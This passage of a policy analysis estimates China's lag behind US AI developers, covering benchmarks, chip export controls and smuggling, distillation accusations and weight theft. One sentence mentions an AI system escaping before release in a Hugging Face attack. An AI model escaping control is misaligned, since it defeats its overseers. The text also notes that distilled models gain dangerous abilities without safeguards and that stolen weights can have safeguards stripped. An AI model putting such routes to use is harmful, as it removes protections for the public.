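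Results also depend on the tools and setup a model is given. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* compares scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Without tools, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 36.8 and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 56.3. With web search and the ability to run code, both scored about 64. Someone planning an attack would use the tools, so a test without them can exaggerate the lag that matters. UK AISI similarly acknowledged that it had not tuned its setup to get the most out of the open models, and so had probably underestimated them slightly.

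All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but American developers often have a stronger unreleased model. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their best systems in July and that longer safety testing delays their releases by about a month. If so, comparing release dates makes China look closer than it is. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, but nobody outside the companies knows how good they are.

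### Catching up or falling behind

Excitement in the week of a model's release is a poor guide to how far Chinese developers are behind. The claim that China has caught up was most popular in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* cited tests by the evaluator Arena, in which Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding tasks such as building web pages. Kimi K3 also finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader ranking of text models. GLM-5.2 had caused similar excitement a month earlier. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the model matched Opus 4.8 on agent tasks, but the American and British institutes found it closer to models from the previous winter.

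A more careful version of this view appeared in October. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* describes how Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence compared scores on LiveBench, a broad set of questions and puzzles. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 points and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Lea put the gap at about 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The trend is evidence of progress, but a gap in test scores doesn't show how far behind Chinese developers are in time, and scores bunch together when a test becomes easy for the strongest models. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

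Some people who accept that Chinese developers lag are surprised by how small the lag is. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* finds it puzzling that American companies have far more resources but "can't seem to pull away in capabilities". A lag that stays at half a year despite those resources suggests that following is much easier than leading.

Others think China is losing ground. In CAISI's chart for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the American trend line rises more steeply than the Chinese one. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap over the same period, and suggested that a US government agency might have a political agenda. Such an agenda would not explain much, because SuperCLUE, a Chinese evaluator, also found a clear gap. In its November results, reported in HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026), Google's Gemini 4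 Argon scored 73.6 points, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 71.8 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 61.5. According to OhmyNews, Tencent also acknowledges that its newest model still trails in research-level mathematics and long programming tasks.

The two trends are partly compatible. If the leaders speed up and the followers stay the same number of months behind, the gap in ability widens while the lag stays constant. scaling01 found that Anthropic was gaining 18 points a year on Epoch's index, or 25 if Mythos Preview counts, against about 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. At those rates, China would never catch up. On the Artificial Analysis index, the same analyst's trend lines had China overtaking the United States in late 2027. Neither projection deserves much weight, since a handful of releases could reverse it. The better tests consistently show that Chinese models remained months behind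 throughout 2026. Qian argues that people keep believing otherwise because many are still reacting to the shock that DeepSeek caused, and suspect that benchmarks miss some hidden Chinese advantage.

### The newest models

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released its weights on 4 November. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, it scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index in late November, while Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. Kimi K3 had scored 57 in July, close to the top, but the July and November scores are not comparable. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index in the meantime so that developers could not train on most of it. If Chinese models benefited more than American ones from training on public tests,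 the November gap is the more accurate measure, though part of it comes from real American progress.

EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro only 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models in early December, apparently without counting Fable 5.2. It also cites another index on which Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American model within 93 days. That figure is hard to weigh equally with CAISI's or Epoch's without knowing what the index contains.

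The best recent estimate of the lag in months comes from Epoch, cited by Tom's Hardware, and puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The comparison is already slightly out of date, because Fable 5.2 has since extended the American lead, while Kimi K3.1 Pro outscores GLM-5.3 on SuperCLUE. According to Tom's Hardware, the lag could grow to nine months because Chinese developers are losing access to foreign chips and to the outputs of American models. Z.ai has reportedly delayed its next releases for lack of chips. No published test has yet measured a lag that long for a Chinese model released in late 2026.

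### Choosing a figure

The lag in general capability on broad and partly private tests is the relevant figure for how long members could slow down before China took the lead. In December 2026 it is about six or seven months. A cautious government would plan for four or five, because the error in these estimates is large and overestimating the lead would be worse than underestimating it.

People preparing for cyberattacks need to know how long after a large jump such as Mythos Preview an equivalent Chinese model will appear. UK AISI's 4 to 7 months does not measure this, because it applies to abilities that American models had by February 2026. scaling01 extrapolated the trend in Chinese models' general scores and estimated March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. The estimate was late December 2026 when based only on Moonshot's or Z.ai's faster recent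 progress.

The lag may have been shorter for exploits. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai and CAISI ran the test separately, so the comparison is rough, and a developer's own figure is not a reliable basis for measuring the gap. Still, defenders who assumed they had the full 11 months could be badly wrong.

None of these evaluations measured how much a Chinese model would help someone make a biological weapon. The science benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning, and CAISI's questions on sensitive biology tested whether a model would answer, without checking whether the answers were right. UK AISI says its cyber results don't support conclusions about other abilities. To estimate how far Chinese models lag on biological misuse, a government would have to commission its own tests or guess from the general lag.

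For loss of control, the models that developers run internally matter most, because a system can escape before release, as one did in the Hugging Face attack. Public tests cannot measure the lag between unreleased models, so the general figure of six or seven months is only a stand-in for it. That figure also describes Chinese developers while they can still buy or rent some foreign chips.

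## Computing power available to China outside a regime

Members of a regime could hardly stop Chinese developers from reading published research, hiring good engineers or building power stations, but they could do much more to limit the supply of chips. A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of chips, and the best ones all depend on a few companies in the United States and allied countries. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington group that traces illicit trade, notes that the design of the most advanced AI chips worldwide depends on American technology, which gives the US government leverage over who gets them.

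An AI chip has two main parts. The logic die does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it supply it with data. Making a good logic die requires lithography machines, which use light to draw circuits on silicon. The Chinese entries in this table come from Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

| Step | Main suppliers outside China | Best Chinese alternative |
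|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD (United States) | Huawei, whose newest chip does about half the arithmetic of Nvidia's H100 from 2022 |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Older types; Chinese versions of the most advanced machines are unlikely before 2030 |
| Manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, which fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea) | CXMT, about two generations behind |

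A chip needs all four, so withholding even one limits Chinese production. The United States has restricted sales of the strongest chips to China since October 2022, and has since tightened those rules and added others on memory. Nvidia responded to the early restrictions by designing weaker chips that it could still sell there.

### China's stock at the end of 2025

Analysts count compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing a chip's speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, adds up the chips that Chinese companies get through every route.

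| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The world's total was about 20 million H100e, so Chinese developers could use roughly 14% of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a lower Chinese share, just over 5% and falling, but it leaves out smuggled chips, which would add two or three percentage points, and rented chips, which would add about five. The United States is far ahead by any of these counts, with Google alone owning about 5 million H100e.

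Smuggling is hard to measure because only the cases that get caught are visible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100e that allegedly went missing on the way to legitimate buyers. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI guessed that such cases reveal about a quarter of the traffic, though the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The second method multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by what each one sells. Combining the two estimates gave 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is more than Zakaria's figure, mainly because Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved more of Nvidia's powerful Blackwell chips in 2025.

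Trade statistics suggest the same. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Chips also arrive through smaller routes. C4ADS (2026) found Chinese procurement records showing that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips as part of larger contracts.

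### What Chinese factories can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much larger, with Huawei's chips equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the upper end of the uncertainty range.

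Memory is Huawei's main constraint. Of the 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 will use slower memory that Chinese factories can supply, which suits only some of the work of answering users' queries. The rest depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or that smugglers brought in later. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

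Huawei also had a reserve of foreign logic dies. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei had acquired over 2.9 million of them from TSMC despite the controls. SMIC can now make enough logic dies to replace them, but slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei chip, compared with about three months for similar work at TSMC. Other Chinese designers want the same factories and memory. One of them, Cambricon, is targeting 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

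CXMT is expanding its HBM production quickly, and a regime meant to last several years has to allow for that. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, could make around 1 million H100e a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. On optimistic assumptions, it could make 12–18 million in 2030. Even the upper figure is less than Nvidia's estimated output for 2026, but it is several times China's total stock of computing power at the end of 2025. Denying China chips would therefore hold it back most in the next two or three years.

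### Imports and rented chips in 2026

Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip two generations behind its best. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the Commerce Department judged each application separately from January 2026, Nvidia could ship no more than half the quantity it sold for use in the United States, and eligible chips carried a 25% tariff.

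Few of the H200 chips reached mainland China, largely because Beijing wants Chinese companies to use Chinese hardware. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that deliveries were still negligible in July. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August, to ByteDance and Tencent. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason.

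An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong have two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's output for the year. A regime that began now might not be able to keep them out of the mainland if Beijing changed its mind. CNA also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules still allow.

Renting the best chips was easier for Chinese companies than buying them, because American rules blocked the purchases but did not clearly stop the companies from using such chips in someone else's data center. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

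BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, says its new rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give Chinese-owned companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The conversion to H100s comes from The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which adds that operators already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), data centres that share work count as one, so a customer cannot get round the limit by splitting a large job between them.

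If the rule works, Chinese developers could lose about 1 million H100e, more than a third of their stock. Enforcement will be difficult because customers can conceal their identity by using intermediaries. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, and the chips used for these systems can also train language models. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

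### From chips to a training run

The time a training run takes is

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the developer actually gets, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP on 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and uses them at 40%. An H100 has roughly that speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The run takes

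10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 58 days.

Fifty thousand such chips are less than 2% of China's estimated stock, and less than 3% of the 1.8 million H100e left after excluding rented chips. The next table repeats the calculation for other hardware. The 20% utilisation is an assumption meant to represent immature software.

| Hardware | Utilisation | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
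|---|---|---|
| 50,000 H100s | 40% | 58 days |
| 50,000 Huawei chips at half the speed | 40% | 116 days |
| 50,000 Huawei chips at half the speed | 20% | 231 days |
| 10,000 H200s, as several Chinese companies received | 40% | 289 days |
| 750 H100s, the new limit on renting | 40% | over 10 years |

No plausible export control would therefore stop China as a whole from training one model of this size. Larger runs would be harder. A run of 10^27 FLOP in the same 58 days would need 500,000 H100s, more than a quarter of the computing power inside China, where several competing companies own the chips.

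The final run also accounts for only a small part of a developer's chip use. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 2.8 million chip-hours, which would have cost about $5.6 million to rent. Allen pointed out in testimony to Congress that this figure left out hundreds of earlier experiments, though many commentators took it as proof that frontier AI had become cheap. The 10^26 run above would take about 69 million chip-hours, 25 times as many as V3, and that also excludes experiments.

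If ten Chinese companies shared the 2.8 million H100e equally and each used half of its share to serve customers, each would have 140,000 left for research. A 50,000-chip training run would occupy more than a third of those for two months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and used about half for research. The same run would occupy 6% of OpenAI's research chips, so OpenAI could test many more ideas at the same time.

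A chip shortage holds a developer back more when AI agents do the research. Each agent running experiments occupies chips, so a developer with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many agents. The shortage therefore gives members some protection against the self-accelerating AI research that worried Amodei, but less against misuse, for which a single capable model may be enough.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

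Chinese companies behave as if they were badly short of chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. That is over $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, while Epoch AI puts Nvidia's much faster B300 at roughly $40,000. Chinese officials reportedly wanted companies to save their H200s for training and to answer users' queries with Chinese chips. Z.ai's reported delays to its next models are also consistent with a shortage.

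Developers have said little in public about how much the controls have harmed them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November rule on renting "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. He has an interest in seeing the rule relaxed, but he would also have reason to play down its effects if he wanted to reassure investors. DeepSeek's experience is better evidence. It tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, with help from Huawei's engineers. According to Epoch AI, they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

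It is harder to estimate how many months of progress China loses to the shortage. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that leading American developers have about 16 times the compute of leading Chinese ones. (Parrack's ratio of nine compares the two countries rather than their leading developers.) On past trends, 16 times the compute should give a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is about half that, and ChinaTalk attributes most of the difference to what Chinese developers gain by following American ones. This suggests that compute matters a great deal, but it is a calculation from trends, and nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without export controls. The lag did not clearly grow between 2023 and 2025, even as Washington tightened the controls, though they may have kept it from shrinking.

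Some people conclude from efficient Chinese models that the controls have failed to restrain Chinese AI. Allen saw some merit in this claim, but rejected the idea that high-performance AI no longer needs huge numbers of chips. Efficiency helps developers that are short of compute, but DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can also use them, on far more hardware. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers have any lasting advantage in efficiency, since companies with more chips can run more experiments to find better methods.

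The growth of Chinese chipmaking is a more serious objection. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that Chinese companies seem to have released their own chips faster as the controls tightened, and that these chips now run popular models and have begun to train some. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. If the controls caused this growth, they led to a few years of shortage and a stronger Chinese industry later. But Beijing wanted its own chips anyway, and its refusal to admit most of the H200s suggests it would have pushed for them without American pressure.

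Chinese developers also appear to have used restricted chips. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on Blackwell chips, which the US government has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The patterns cannot show whether the developers used smuggled chips or rented them abroad. Either way, some of the strongest Chinese models may owe their quality to hardware that a well-enforced regime would withhold.

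### How the count goes wrong

Even the lowest total is 36 times the 50,000 chips in the example, so errors in these estimates hardly affect the conclusion that China can train one model. Such errors matter much more for judging how fast Chinese research could go, or what share of the world's compute a regime would cover.

Raw chip counts are the easiest figures to misread. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's weakened H20 chips, which together equal only 224,000 H100s in computing power. Some reports count dies instead of chips. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports that Huawei plans to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. Huawei's newest chip contains two logic dies, so 1.6 million dies would make only 800,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips.

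Converting all chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) introduces another error because the measure ignores memory. An H20 does far less arithmetic than an H100 but may be better for running models for users. If Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its projected output for 2028 is about 1% of Nvidia's in arithmetic and 3.2% in memory bandwidth. Rated speeds also overstate the computing power a developer gets if the software is poor or chips have broken down, and Nvidia does not repair large clusters of smuggled chips.

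The largest unknown is how many chips China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the figure between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would answer. Zakaria doubted that Chinese developers could use distant data centres for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data. A reader objected that distance is not a major barrier to training, and that Chinese limits on exporting user data probably matter more. The reader is probably right about distance, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre. If so, losing access to rented chips would hurt Chinese developers more than Zakaria's view implies.

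A single discovery can also change the smuggling estimate substantially. Zakaria's central figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public.

Many of the published numbers come from the same few people. Zakaria took most of his import figures and all his Huawei figures from Epoch AI, and Epoch AI based part of its smuggling model on an earlier study that Zakaria also used, so agreement between their totals is weaker confirmation than it seems. Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, used a separate method, estimating how much compute China's AI companies would need for the work they do. He also got about 2.8 million H100e, but he called the method less precise and warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

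An official Chinese figure provides a rough independent check. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025 (one petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second). If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China. If it is for 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast, it equals only about 800,000.

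## How outside developers learn from the leaders

Chinese models trail American ones by only half a year, although the leading American developers have many times more compute. One reason is that following takes fewer resources than leading. ChinaTalk compares it to drafting in cycling, where the rider behind saves energy because the one in front blocks the wind. A Chinese developer can read what the leaders publish, see which of their ideas work, buy the same training material, hire their former employees, or train on the answers the leaders' models give. Someone can also steal secrets or a finished model on its behalf. Members of a regime control some of these routes but have almost no control over others.

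### Papers, products, purchases and people

Developers who follow a published method do not have to repeat the failed experiments that led to it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release.

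Knowing that an approach works is sometimes enough for other developers to reproduce it. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. Several other developers had their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its model, R1, with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and guesses that o1 took about ten times as much. Rules on publication can't stop developers from learning this way, because anyone who sells a product reveals that it is possible.

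Copying still takes time and chips. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for the training run, while the leaders kept advancing. Epoch AI also notes that MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, use more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which shows that they still need to do their own research even though they can read about American work.

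Developers also buy training material. Much of it now consists of practice tasks, such as working in a simulated office or repairing a broken program, with software that checks the result. According to ChinaTalk, frontier companies pay a premium for the newest tasks and datasets, and the suppliers often sell them more widely and far more cheaply some months later. A follower that waits can buy the same material for less. This route looks easier to regulate than most, since a regime could bind suppliers in member states as chip controls bind Nvidia.

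Staff carry knowledge between the United States and China in both directions. Epoch AI puts pay for junior researchers at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a Stanford finding that far fewer foreign experts now move to the United States. Engineers who never leave China don't bring home American secrets, but they do add to Chinese developers' own research ability.

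### What distillation transfers

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the replies. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes four uses of the stronger model:

- It writes new practice problems and worked answers.
- It reveals its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that leads to an answer.
- It cleans other training data by spotting errors and duplicates.
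- It grades the weaker model's attempts, so that the weaker model can learn from trial and error.

The last use matters most on hard tasks, where a simple program can't check the answer. For example, only a very capable model can judge whether a large piece of software still works fully after someone rewrites it in another programming language.

DeepSeek trained several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on R1's output, and the results give some idea of what carries over from one model to another. The table gives scores that Epoch AI collected on competition mathematics (MATH), harder olympiad-style problems (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

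| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student model could still do routine mathematics, but science scores fell much faster as the models got smaller. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI also treats as distilled, similarly do worse on tasks that need a lot of remembered knowledge. A student model can learn a way of working from examples, but it needs size and broad training to retain facts.

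Distillation also doesn't replace reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and error on practice tasks. Epoch AI thinks developers with little compute will still have to do that stage themselves. It also regards distillation mainly as a way to get close to the leader, and a developer would need something else to get ahead.

For a safety regime, the important question is whether distillation transfers dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in the company's own research, distillation could help a model reach dangerous capabilities in biology or cyber even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. The safeguards did not transfer, a problem the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also warns about. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, so somebody else should test it,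 but it is plausible because general reasoning helps in nearly every subject.

Coding skill seems to be the easiest to copy. American companies now hide much of their models' reasoning, but as ChinaTalk points out, a customer can still see which files a coding agent edits and which tests it runs. Chinese developers can train on those actions and check the resulting code themselves. This would help explain why Kimi K3 came close to the leaders at coding but failed to turn any of 41 browser flaws into a full exploit. CNAS warns against reading too much into such patterns, because developers who put their scarce chips into economically useful skills would produce the same results.

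### The accusations of 2026

In February OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' output, according to Just Security. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to question Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against its own model but didn't name anyone responsible.

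Anthropic then accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities in a letter to two senators (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Reuters, 2026). In its September misuse report, Anthropic named seven companies: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. The September figures in the table come from Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) and, for Moonshot, from The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

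| Anthropic's statement | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million | before 23 February |
| February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | before 23 February |
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | before 23 February |
| June | Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April–5 June |
| September | Alibaba | over 151 million | May–July |
| September | Moonshot | over 23 million | May–July |
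| September | DeepSeek | over 12 million | 14 days in July |

The two Alibaba figures overlap in time, so they can't be added. The number of exchanges also doesn't equal the amount of training data. Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' questions to Claude, and that Moonshot showed customers Claude's replies as if they came from Kimi. Some of the traffic therefore served customers as well as training. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude for help with its AI research, a benefit separate from distillation.

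CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, an American researcher on open models, that the exchanges disclosed in February contained 150–400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. CNAS says that even divided among the three companies, this is orders of magnitude more than the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples used for R1. An equal share would be 50–133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times as much. But DeepSeek had only about 1% of the exchanges, which on Lambert's assumptions means at most 4 billion tokens. As of February, the evidence was far stronger against MiniMax than against DeepSeek.

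The US government has also accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. The White House alleged "industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo of 23 April. On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that the agencies dispute DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost because it excludes the value of the distilled data.

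Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that US agencies claim Moonshot took "significant" data from Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Fable's answers could have influenced only the last weeks of training. That could still matter, because developers teach coding and agent skills late in training.

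Chinese commentators mostly answer that distillation is normal. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a widely accepted industry technique. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, a report in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, the former dean of SenseTime's Intelligence Industry Research Institute, accusing Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Critics also question the accusers' record. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Elon Musk has admitted in court that xAI trained on OpenAI's output.

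None of these replies denies that the exchanges took place, and Anthropic says it matched some of the traffic to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Within China, Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan, has urged Chinese AI companies to "break free from their reliance on shortcuts", according to CNAS. The claim that Chinese developers distil American models on a large scale therefore seems well supported. The claim that distillation is the core of their strategy is much weaker. The volume of exchanges alone doesn't show how much better the Chinese models became. Anthropic also used its June letter to ask Congress for tighter chip controls and penalties, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

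### Theft of secrets and weights

Victims of espionage may never notice it, so court cases show only the minimum amount that occurs. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while setting up a company in China. Such documents would help a rival build and run large clusters, but they don't contain a model.

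Stealing a leader's weights would help an outside developer far more. The thief would have the model at once, without a training run, and could remove its safeguards. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. The advantage would fade as the leader built better models, and the thief would still need chips to run the stolen model and train a successor.

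*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American policy institute RAND, describes 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defines five levels of security. The highest level should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, but according to the report, no company could yet reach it. That assessment is two years old. CNAS notes that American developers have since invested heavily in protecting weights and watching for disloyal staff, but a company can't easily prove that it would withstand a determined intelligence service.

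Theft matters especially to a regime that holds dangerous models back. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. Restricting access prevents distillation but doesn't stop a spy from stealing the model. A thief would gain more from a strong model the longer members keep it unreleased.

### How much of China's progress depends on following

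ChinaTalk estimates that China is 6–7 months behind and would be 13–14 months behind if it could not follow American developers closely. The first figure is close to Epoch AI's average of seven months. The second starts from the Institute for Progress (IFP)'s calculation that 16 times the compute should give a lead of about 13 months. IFP then used what evidence it could find, such as the R1 experiments, to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.

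If a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months and each doubling is worth the same, each of the four doublings is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. Winning back 6.5 months is therefore equivalent to two doublings, or four times the compute. Epoch AI arrived at a similar range in its own review, guessing that distillation narrows a tenfold gap "several times", though it called the evidence patchy. The next table applies IFP's scale to other values, starting from a present lag of 6.5 months.

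| Distillation is worth as much as | Months gained | Lag without distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the compute | 3.25 | about 10 months |
| 4 times the compute | 6.5 | 13 months |
| 8 times the compute | 9.75 | about 16 months |

All three rows are compatible with "several times". The starting ratio is also uncertain. If the advantage were tenfold instead of 16-fold, compute alone would explain a lead of about 11 months, and distillation would have reduced that lead by only four or five months. The small models in the R1 experiments may also be a poor guide to what happens when a developer with a strong model of its own adds distilled data.

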